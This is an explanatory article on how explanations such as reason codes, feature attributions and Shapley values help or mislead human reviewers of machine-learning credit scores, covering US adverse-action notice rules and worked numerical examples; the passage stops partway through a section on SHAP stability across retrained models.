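# Explanations for the people who review AI-assisted credit decisions

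## How a model and a reviewer share a credit decision

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fail to repay. Lenders long did this with simple statistical models, and many now use machine learning. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites European Banking Authority figures showing that 54% of European banks were using AI to score credit or assess creditworthiness in November 2024. Often a reviewer (a loan officer, underwriter or analyst) reads the score and can decide differently.

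A credit decision support system scores the application and shows the result to the reviewer. It can also display reasons for the score, comparisons with other applicants and warnings about the data. Designers intend these explanations to help the reviewer tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one, but it is less clear whether they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments from many fields on people who decide with AI advice, and found mixed results.

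### From application to notice

Suppose someone applies for a $12,000 personal loan. The lender collects income, job and housing details from the form, and a payment history from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. A model uses these to estimate the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a stated period. The lender chooses what counts as failing. Lenders serving low-risk borrowers commonly treat 90 days or more of missed payments as a sign of a "bad" account, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, a US bank supervisor. The chapter's text dates from 2007.

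Logistic regression is still the most common model for this job, as Schwartz and colleagues note, largely because people can read it. It adds up weighted inputs to get a number z, the logarithm of the odds of default, and converts z to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the lender's model has only three inputs:

z = −3.2 + 0.015 × (card utilisation, in percent) + 0.6 × (missed payments in two years) − 0.05 × (years with current employer)

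Utilisation is the share of available card credit that the applicant is using. This applicant has 70% utilisation, one missed payment and four years in the job, so z, the log-odds of default, is −1.75 and the probability of default is 14.8%. The missed payment alone multiplies the odds of default by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no short formula that shows a reviewer these effects, which is why there is demand for separate explanation methods.

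The lender's policy then converts the probability into a recommendation. Here the system recommends approval below 10% and refusal above it. Files between 7% and 20% go to a reviewer with the recommendation. The reviewer checks the file, perhaps phones the applicant, and decides. If the lender refuses credit, it notifies the applicant, and US law requires it to give the main reasons.

There are three common ways to divide the work. The software can decide alone, so that normally nobody reads the file. It can refer borderline cases to a reviewer, as in the example. The FDIC describes this as a cut-off band, a range of scores in which applicants get additional judgmental review. Or a person can decide every case, with the score as one input. In an older article on mortgages, the Boston Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, called "override" a misnomer for this last approach,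 because the scoring model's designers never meant it to give the definitive answer.

The arrangement also determines which files a reviewer sees. A reviewer who decides every case sees many obvious ones, while one who works through a referral queue sees files near the cutoff, where a small error in one input can reverse the recommendation.

### What the reviewer needs to find out

A reviewer with the 14.8% file open asks whether the data is right, whether the score is reliable for this applicant, what drove the score, and what the reviewer knows that is missing from the model's data. Research on explanation methods is mostly about what drove the score, which may not be the most important question for a given file.

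In this case the data is wrong. The applicant owes $3,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit, a utilisation of 35%, but the card issuer never reported the limit to the bureau. The FDIC explains that a scoring model might then use the customer's highest-ever balance in place of the limit. Here that balance was $5,000, so the model calculated utilisation as 70%. With the correct figure, the probability of default is 9.3% and the recommendation changes from refusal to approval. An explanation that ranks utilisation as a leading factor would direct the reviewer to the right line of the file, but the reviewer can catch the mistake only by seeing the balance and limit used to calculate the percentage. A signal summary, a short account of the data that raised or lowered the assessed risk, can include both values.

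A score that is reliable on average may be unreliable for a particular applicant. Most scores only rank people by risk, so a lender has to calibrate them by adjusting them until predicted default rates match observed ones. In an FDIC example, a bureau chart shows one in 20 borrowers at a given score going bad, but five in 20 do so at the bank using it. The score may still rank borrowers correctly, but a reviewer who reads it as a 5% risk greatly underestimates the risk. Models also lose accuracy when a lender applies them to a kind of borrower or loan outside the data that built them, or when a recession arrives that the historical data did not include. A reviewer cannot detect these problems from one file, so someone has to add a limitation note to the screen, such as "few applicants with under a year of credit history in the development data".

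A reviewer may also have soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that isn't in the data. Suppose the applicant missed the payment during a hospital stay. The model counts the missed payment but has no input for its cause. The FDIC describes overrides as a way to bring in information that the scoring system does not consider, though it also warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff at all. These positions are compatible if reviewers override only on information the score lacks. A reviewer who approves because the applicant has kept the same job for four years counts that fact twice, since the model has already taken 0.2 off the log-odds for it. To avoid this, the reviewer has to know which inputs the model used, and an explanation of the score helps with that.

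### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds come up repeatedly in research on credit. The examples all describe the uncorrected file.

| Explanation | What it gives the reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each input's share of the difference between this score and a reference score | Compared with someone at 30% utilisation with no missed payments, utilisation and the missed payment each added 0.6 to the log-odds. |
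| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have changed the output | At 40% utilisation the model would have recommended approval. |
| Rule | Conditions under which the model gives the same output always or nearly always | Utilisation above 60%, a missed payment and under nine years in the job: refusal. |
| Similar past cases | Earlier applicants who resemble this one | Of the three closest past borrowers, two repaid and one defaulted. |
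| Written narrative | An account in sentences | High card use and a recent missed payment raise the risk; four years with one employer lowers it a little. |

Small design choices change what a reviewer can conclude from each of these. A feature attribution depends on the method and on the baseline, which is the reference applicant or population. For example, this applicant's card use would contribute nothing against a baseline of 70% utilisation. LIME fits a simple model around the individual case, and its contributions need not add up to the prediction. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes this as a drawback compared with SHAP, whose contributions do add up. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

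*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) built four kinds of explanation for an online loan task. Participants saw either a bar for each input pointing for or against the prediction; a rule with its precision (how often it correctly gives the model's output) and coverage (how many cases it applies to); three counterfactual applicants; or the three nearest applicants from the training data, each with the model's prediction. A demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, instead showed the loan officer whether similar customers had repaid. The two screens of similar applicants look much alike, but only repayment outcomes are evidence about risk. The model's predictions show at most that it treats similar people similarly, and it could be wrong about all of them.

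Narrative explanations are older than language models. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that trains on past decisions and the reasons loan officers wrote for them, then gives the current officer a reason in the same vocabulary. The reason will sound familiar, but it may not describe how the model reached its score.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Raees and Papangelis point out that an explanation can misdescribe a decision even when the prediction is correct. Suppose the narrative for the 14.8% file gave a short employment history as the reason. The reviewer phones the employer, is reassured and approves the application, but the utilisation error stays in the applicant's record for the next lender. A faithful explanation would have named the 70% utilisation figure that the model used, and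 the reviewer might then have found that it was wrong.

### Applicants and validators need something else

A refused applicant mostly wants to know why they were refused and what to change. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, illustrates this with an explanation by similarity, in which the applicant learns that a similar person was also refused. That may help a scientist validate the model, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on. The applicant can act on a counterfactual explanation of how different card balances would have changed the decision, provided the data is right.

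Model validators check whether the model is fit for use and have little interest in any one applicant. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from three US bank supervisors, describes their work as examining the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance is not binding, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from one of the three, withdrew the 2011 guidance that banks had worked from and a 1997 document on credit scoring.

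The literature is less settled on what the reviewer needs. Arya and colleagues propose showing the loan officer similar past cases to help check whether a recommendation is justified. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* proposes showing the credit officer the key features behind the decision, so that the officer can form a view and contest it. Both are reasonable design proposals, but neither shows which display leads officers to better decisions.

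### Right and wrong reliance

To test that, researchers have to distinguish following the model's recommendation from following it when it is right. Overreliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| Model wrong | Overreliance | Correct override |

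The average rate of agreement combines agreement with correct recommendations and agreement with wrong ones, so it is a poor measure of whether review improves decisions. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 files, and two reviewers each agree with it 80% of the time. The first overrides only the 20 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 files right. The second overrides 20 correct recommendations and follows every wrong one, and so gets 60 right, which is worse than the model alone.

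More generally, let a be the share of recommendations that are right, u the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides, and o the share of wrong ones that the reviewer follows. Agreement is a(1 − u) + (1 − a)o. Accuracy is a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o), and it exceeds the model's own accuracy only if (1 − a)(1 − o) is greater than au. The condition is harsh when the model is good. If the model is right nine times in ten and the reviewer catches half its errors, overriding just one right recommendation in 18 cancels the whole gain. (This treats all mistakes as equally costly. A lender would not, since a default on $12,000 usually loses more than the interest forgone on a good borrower.)

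Cau and Spano measured reliance as how often participants agreed with the model, whether or not it was right. The model was right on five of the eight loans in the main session, so a participant who always agreed would have had the highest possible reliance and made three wrong decisions. Someone who decided every loan correctly would have agreed with the model on only five. Cau and Spano also recorded whether the model was right on each loan, which makes it possible to distinguish agreement when it was right from agreement when it was wrong.

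Another weakness of measuring agreement is that a reviewer may have reached the same view without the model. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that start from the reviewer's own first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switched when their first answer was wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the model was wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. A lender can't calculate either measure if its reviewers see the score as soon as they open the file, because there is no first answer to compare.

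Lenders also lack the recorded right answer that experimenters have for every file. If a model estimates a 9.3% chance of default, about one in 11 such borrowers should default, so one default does not prove the estimate wrong. A lender can therefore judge its model and its reviewers only over groups of loans. It also observes repayment only on loans it made. If a reviewer follows a mistaken recommendation to approve, the lender sees the default, but if a reviewer follows a mistaken recommendation to refuse, the lender cannot tell that refusal from a correct one. The FDIC expects banks to track how their overrides perform, but repayment records can cover only the loans that reviewers approved against the recommendation, not the applicants they refused against it.

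## Reason codes in US credit denials

US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, now written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements the Act. Lenders commonly meet the requirement with reason codes, standard phrases such as "length of credit history" that each name a principal factor behind the refusal. Since lenders have to produce these phrases anyway, they can easily show them to reviewers as well.

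### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A notice of adverse action must be in writing and include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a statement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also either state the specific reasons or explain how to get them. An applicant who asks within 60 days of the notice is entitled to the reasons within 30 days of the request. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

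The lender must give specific reasons, and these must be the "principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The section rules out saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your probability of default was above our cutoff" would not be enough for the $12,000 loan. Congress wanted refused applicants to learn something more useful, such as that they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

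The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that denies credit based on a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a principal factor just because the applicant might find it odd. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

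The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it states that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful". This is advice rather than a strict limit, because the commentary also requires lenders to disclose every principal reason, and a denial could have five.

The lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" when it denied credit because the applicant had moved in too recently. Codes reused for reviewers may therefore satisfy the regulation but leave out the direction and size of a factor's effect and the applicant's actual value.

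A second list of reasons often comes with the credit report. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing an application must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries (requests to see the person's credit report). Because these factors explain only the score, under the commentary they do not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. A bureau's key factors and the lender's reason codes could appear on a reviewer's screen in nearly identical words, so each list needs a label.

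### When a reviewer makes the refusal

When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgment, the commentary ties the reasons to the part of the process the applicant failed. The table applies this to the lender in the $12,000 example, which sends files between 7% and 20% to a reviewer.

| Probability of default | How the refusal happens | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | The software refuses without review | Factors that the model scored |
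| 7% to 20% | A reviewer assesses the file and refuses | Both the model's factors and the reviewer's |
| Below 7% | The file passes the model, but an employee refuses it after a later check | Factors that the employee reviewed |

The commentary calls the range in the middle row a "gray band". Suppose the reviewer corrects the applicant's card utilisation, which lowers the probability of default to 9.3%, and then finds from the payslips that the applicant earns too little to make the repayments. The model has no input for income. If software fills in the notice from the model's output alone, the notice will list card use and a missed payment but omit income, the actual reason for the denial.

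When a person decides without a scoring system, the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. No one can recover those factors from a model afterwards, so the lender needs the reviewer to record them at the time of the decision. In the gray band, the remark about four reasons applies to the combined total, so the model's reasons and the reviewer's share one short list.

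The commentary does not address a reviewer who accepts a recommendation to refuse credit without examining the file. On a plain reading, there would be no judgmental factors to disclose, and the notice would contain only the model's reasons. If reviewers confirm the suggested codes with one click, the record would be the same for this reviewer as for one who agreed after spending half an hour on the file.

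A lender that offers a smaller loan may still have to send an adverse action notice. If the reviewer offers $8,000 and the applicant doesn't accept, the lender must send the notice within 90 days of telling the applicant about the offer. It can avoid a second letter by including the reasons with the offer.

### One scorecard, two main reasons

A points scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. A higher total means lower risk. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 175. To select the reasons for the denial, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group. The table shows this comparison for two reference groups, using invented numbers.

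| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall against them | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 30 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of history | 45 | 65 | 20 | 55 | 10 |
| Delinquencies | 60 | 62 | 2 | 70 | 10 |
| Inquiries | 40 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 27 | 230 | 55 |

The main reason for refusal depends on the comparison group, even when the scorecard, the applicant and the decision are the same. It is length of credit history when the applicant is compared with people who only just passed, and credit utilisation when the applicant is compared with all applicants.

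The commentary gives two examples of acceptable methods for selecting reasons. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. Two lenders could therefore properly list different reasons first for the same applicant, such as "length of credit history" and "credit utilisation".

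The results differ because people who barely pass this scorecard also tend to have high card use. They average only 35 points for utilisation but make up for it with long credit histories. This applicant's card use is therefore high compared with applicants in general, but not compared with those who barely pass.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference group close to the standard for approval. They reason that a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and that applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of qualifying than from a comparison with someone well inside the accepted range. This is a recommendation to lenders, since the commentary also permits the comparison with all applicants.

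In the scorecard above, their argument from usefulness is weaker than it sounds. The applicant is 25 points short of the 200 needed to pass. Raising the score for length of history to the level of people who barely passed would add only 20 points, while raising the utilisation score to the average of all applicants would add 30, enough to pass. The applicant can also improve utilisation by paying down a card, whereas a longer history takes years. With other numbers, the comparison with people who barely passed could easily give the more useful answer. Even here, an applicant who matched them on both history and utilisation would reach exactly 200.

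Comparing a borderline file with those the lender just accepts helps a reviewer judge whether it deserves an override. Comparing it with applicants generally may be better for finding data errors, such as an unreported card limit, which could produce a very low score for utilisation. However, Section 1002.9 does not require a lender to name its reference group or list the reasons in a particular order. A reviewer who sees only the codes therefore can't tell which comparison produced them, or whether the first code had the largest shortfall.

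### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The commentary's two methods subtract one set of points from another, which works because a scorecard gives each factor its own score. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such scores, so these methods do not apply directly, and the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution another way, such as with Shapley values.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a denial accurately. It concluded that the notice duty applied regardless of the technology. A lender could not use a complex model that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. An endnote discussed explanation methods that lenders apply to a finished model. Because these methods only approximate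 the model, the CFPB expected lenders to be able to validate their accuracy and warned that this might be impossible for some models.

Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023, and the CFPB (2024) later printed it in the Federal Register. It covered the CFPB's sample notices, which include a checklist of common reasons. Under the circular, a lender could not just tick the nearest box if the true reason was missing from the list. In one example, a model rejects an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

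The same vagueness can mislead a reviewer. Someone who reads "insufficient projected income" will check the payslips, perhaps find a good salary, and conclude that the model got the income wrong. They will not learn that the model lowered the score because the applicant is, say, a musician, which they might have questioned for other reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", with the CFPB still reviewing which documents to keep. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary from a consumer law group, the CFPB's notice of withdrawal did not dispute the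 content or conclusions of any of the documents.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements. Much of their content came from Regulation B and its commentary, which remain in force, including the rule against ticking the closest box on a sample form. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's stated view on how these rules apply to complex models: the conclusion that lenders can't use a model if its reasons can't be identified, the expectation that lenders can validate approximate explanations, and the examples about professions and shopping. A lender could now dispute those points without contradicting current CFPB guidance, but section 1002.9 contains no exception for complex models.

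People can also disagree about which accurate reasons a notice should list. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds of default when they occur together, and nothing when either occurs alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was wrong, the two listed reasons would give neither the applicant nor a reviewer cause to check it.

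A lender could instead change one factor at a time and see what happens. This test catches the utilisation problem but fails in another case the paper describes, where a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the test identifies neither factor as a reason. The regulation's requirement to name the principal reasons doesn't determine how a lender should treat such combinations.

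### What the April 2026 rule changed

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule published on April 22, 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a lender's neutral policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers statements that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. Finally, it restricted special purpose credit programs, which lend to groups that would otherwise not get credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. The changes took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

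The rule did not change the notice duty in section 1002.9. It amended sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and parts of the commentary, but not section 1002.9 or the commentary on it. The CFPB also determined that the rule imposed no new or revised disclosure requirements. Under one amended comment, lenders must still send the section 1002.9 notice when they turn someone away from a special purpose program.

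Removing the effects test from Regulation B may indirectly affect reason codes. Discrimination under the regulation is now limited to disparate treatment, in which a lender treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic or deliberately uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for one. Shanklin and colleagues point out that notices mainly deter this kind of discrimination, since a lender that must give its true grounds has a harder time hiding an unlawful one. According to the revised commentary, disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines a scoring system with individual discretion. If reviewers override refusals for some applicants but not for others with similar files, the reasons they record will be important evidence of why.

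### The reason code as a field on the reviewer's screen

Suppose the reviewer sees only the scorecard applicant's total of 175, a recommendation to refuse, and two codes: length of credit history and credit utilisation. These are the applicant's two largest shortfalls against people who just passed. The reviewer can start with them, but they leave out much of what the reviewer needs to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

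Reason codes do not mention anything in the applicant's favour. This applicant matches the near-passes on inquiries and is only two points behind them on delinquencies, so the applicant's payment record is about as good as that of people the lender accepts. A letter explaining a refusal can reasonably leave this out, but a reviewer weighs the whole file. If the screen doesn't show that the score already reflects the payment record, the reviewer may count it again as a reason to override the model.

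The codes also don't show the size of each effect. The applicant scored 20 points lower than the near-passes on length of history and 5 points lower on utilisation, but the two codes give these equal weight. The same two codes could describe someone who missed the pass mark by two points or by a hundred. The codes omit the values behind them, such as the balance and limit that would have exposed the error in the $12,000 file.

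A reason code doesn't indicate whether the score is reliable. "Length of credit history" reads the same whether the lender developed the scorecard on thousands of people with short histories or on a handful. Regulation B addresses reliability elsewhere. A scoring system can use age as a predictive factor only if it qualifies as statistically sound, which requires the lender to revalidate it periodically, for example by checking delinquency rates in each band of scores. The reviewer doesn't see the results of this revalidation unless there is a limitation note.

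The law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, so a system designed to meet that requirement may produce no reason codes for an application it recommends approving. Its reviewers then get the least help in catching loans to people who will default, an error that usually costs the lender more than refusing someone who would have repaid.

There is still a good case for showing reviewers the codes. They are short, and a reviewer with a long queue is more likely to read four phrases than a page of text. They are also standard. According to the CFPB, proper use of its sample forms satisfies the requirement to state reasons. Because the same phrases can recur across thousands of files, a lender can count how often its reviewers override refusals based on length of credit history, and later check how many of those borrowers repaid.

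Reason codes are also easy to audit, at least with a scorecard. Anyone with the applicant's points, the reference averages and the selection rule can redo the subtraction and check the codes. A free-form narrative would be much harder to check. And if the reviewer and the applicant see the same reasons, the reviewer will understand the applicant who calls about a wrong credit limit.

The lender could add some of the missing information with almost no extra work, because its software has already calculated it. To select "length of credit history", the software compared the applicant's 45 points with an average of 65 among people who barely passed. It can print both numbers beside the code, name the reference group, and list the factors with little or no shortfall underneath. The lender could leave its notice to the applicant unchanged.

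## Shapley values for one loan application

When a model has no scorecard points to subtract, a lender can use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and the baseline risk among the model's inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the players are inputs such as card utilisation and length of credit history, and the gain is the difference in risk.

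### Four probabilities and two shares

Here are a model's estimates of the probability of default for four kinds of applicant, with invented numbers:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utilisation | 5% | 9% |
| High utilisation | 7% | 21% |

The estimate is 21% for this applicant, who has high utilisation and a short history, and 5% for the baseline, someone with neither. Shapley values divide the difference of 16 percentage points between those two features.

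The calculation starts at the baseline and switches one input at a time to the applicant's value. Utilisation adds 2 percentage points if it is switched first (5% to 7%) and 12 if it is switched after history (9% to 21%). Its Shapley value is the average, 7 points. A short history adds 4 points if it is switched first and 14 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is 9. The two values add up to 16 points, the full rise from 5% to 21%.

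For a model with d inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent, which in this example means they have the baseline's values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is one half for each set.

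Each extra input doubles the number of combinations. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, describes the exact calculation as practical for up to about 20 inputs, or roughly a million combinations per applicant. With more inputs, software usually approximates the values. Kernel SHAP fits a regression to a sample of the combinations, while Tree SHAP saves time by using the structure of tree-based models.

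Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the log-odds of default, the scale on which lenders typically fit these models. On that scale, the applicant's gap of 1.62 splits into 0.67 for utilisation and 0.95 for history. Utilisation's share of the gap falls only from 44% to 42%, but the unit still matters on a reviewer's screen because one input's log-odds share can't be converted exactly into percentage points.

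### How a reviewer would read the shares

Suppose the lender recommends refusal when the estimated risk is above 10%, and a reviewer decides every case. The screen shows a 21% risk and, compared with a 5% baseline, "high utilisation +7, short history +9". The reviewer then finds that the utilisation figure is wrong because a card issuer never reported a limit. Rerunning the model with the correct figure gives an estimate of 9%, which changes the recommendation to approval. A reviewer who instead takes 7 from 21, as would be natural, gets 14% and upholds the refusal.

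Removing high utilisation lowers the estimate by 12 points, more than its Shapley value of 7, because it also removes all the extra risk that the model adds when high utilisation and a short history occur together. The Shapley value gives half of that extra risk to each input, so an input's share is not the amount by which the estimate would change if only that input changed. The separate effects of changing utilisation (12 points) and history (14 points) add up to 26 points, which is more than the whole gap, because each includes all of the extra risk.

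The shares also depend on the baseline, even though the applicant and the model stay the same:

| Baseline | Utilisation | History | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal utilisation, long history (5%) | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| High utilisation, long history (7%) | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal utilisation, short history (9%) | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The second baseline has the same utilisation as the applicant, so a reviewer would see "utilisation 0, short history +14" and have little reason to check the card limits. The same data error would still reverse the recommendation. The display does correctly explain why this applicant looks riskier than other people with high card use. It would suit a reviewer who knows that the applicant recently moved from abroad and has a long credit record there.

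The choice of baseline matters just as much when the baseline is a group of applicants. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and compared refused applicants with applicants who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of those who had narrowly passed. When the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27%, revolving credit (card balances and limits) contributed most.

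Showing the baseline's values beside the applicant's on the screen, and adding a button that reruns the model with a corrected input, would prevent most of these misreadings. With the button, the reviewer wouldn't have to subtract shares.

### What stands in for an absent input

The example filled in absent inputs with the values of one reference person. Other versions of the method fill them in other ways, and the results can differ greatly when inputs are correlated, as credit variables often are.

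Consider a model that estimates a 4% risk at normal utilisation and 12% at high utilisation. It also receives the number of cards near their limit but ignores it. Half of all applicants have high utilisation, and they are exactly the ones with several cards near the limit. For one of these applicants, at 12%, the shares in percentage points are:

| Method | What replaces an absent input | Utilisation | Cards near limit |
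|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The values of one reference applicant, here with low values on both | 8 | 0 |
| Marginal | Values drawn from all applicants, whatever this applicant's other inputs are | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional | Values drawn from applicants who match on the inputs that are present | 2 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Values drawn from applicants whom the model would approve, here below 10% | 8 | 0 |

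The conditional method gives half the credit to the number of cards near their limit, which the model never uses, because that number helps predict high utilisation, and so the model's output, when the utilisation figure is unknown. This describes the data reasonably well but misrepresents how the model works. A US lender relying on it could name a factor that had no effect on the score, and a reviewer who corrected the number of cards would find that the estimate didn't change.

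The fixed and marginal methods avoid this problem but create applicants who could not exist. They might combine the applicant's $5,000 balance with someone else's $500 limit and a third person's 20% utilisation. The model was not trained on any such record, so its output for one may be meaningless, but that output is still included in the average.

Refused applicants want to know what separates them from people who got the loan, and the counterfactual method comes close to showing this. The version used in the table filters past applicants by the model's output. Another version searches for changes to this applicant's data that would produce the desired result, and what it finds depends on how the software measures distance between applicants. With either version, the explanations may change when the lender moves its cutoff, even if the model stays the same.

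Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight such definitions on five datasets, two of them from consumer credit. The marginal definitions ranked inputs much like one another. A baseline of all zeros did not agree with them, and the conditional definition also departed from their pattern. (When risk analysts used the explanations, the choice affected how clear they found them but not how accurately they decided.)

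Approximating the shares adds further disagreement. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a fast neural network to predict the shares and compared its results with a slower, more thorough calculation using the same definition. The two agreed on the most important input about 90% of the time with the zero baseline, 63% with the conditional definition and 53% with the search-based counterfactual definition. A lender that needs explanations in milliseconds may therefore give a different first reason from the one its chosen definition implies.

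LIME, which fits a simple model around one applicant, is a poor substitute for Shapley values here. Nair and colleagues point out that a refused applicant and an approved reference can be far apart, so a straight-line approximation near one of them may not fit the path between them.

### Why a share is not a cause of default

A Shapley value describes how the model arrived at its estimate. High utilisation may raise the estimate because past borrowers with high utilisation defaulted more often. Those borrowers may have defaulted because they lost their jobs, which may also have driven up their card balances. The Shapley calculation would assign utilisation a share of the estimate whether or not high utilisation caused the defaults.

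An applicant could pay off a $5,000 card balance with money borrowed from a relative. If the model had no record of the new debt, it would lower its estimate, even though the applicant would still owe $5,000. A reviewer who sees "+7 for utilisation" therefore has reason to check the card data and ask what the balance was for, but the figure is not evidence that paying down the card would make this person more likely to repay the loan.

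Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish an input's contribution to the score from the information it adds about default. In their illustration, the default rate is 10% among applicants with the same credit record, leaving out card information. Including this applicant's card information raises the rate to 20%, which multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. They call the natural logarithm of 2.25, which is 0.81, the conditional weight of evidence.

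A feature's conditional weight of evidence can be far from its Shapley value. If two columns record the same delinquency, neither adds information once the other is known, so each has a conditional weight of evidence of zero, even though the model may use one or both heavily. Utilisation may account for a large share of the score gap yet add little information about financial stress beyond what missed payments and inquiries provide. A reviewer who treats "high utilisation" and "recent missed payment" as two independent warnings may be counting one problem twice.

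Sudjianto and Burakov make clear that conditional weight of evidence isn't causal either. It compares what a lender would predict before and after learning about the cards, and does not describe what would happen if the applicant's balance changed. It is also hard to estimate on real data, where nobody knows the true values, so Sudjianto and Burakov tested its accuracy on simulated files.

### A hundred models trained on the same accounts

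Lenders retrain their models, and training often involves random choices. If those choices alone can change the explanation, a reviewer has less reason to trust it. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested for this effect on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, using data from April to September 2005 to predict default the following month. About 22% of the accounts defaulted.

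They trained 100 models with XGBoost, a widely used method for building ensembles of decision trees, changing only the random seed. For each model, they added up the absolute SHAP values of each of 79 inputs across all accounts and ranked the inputs by the totals.

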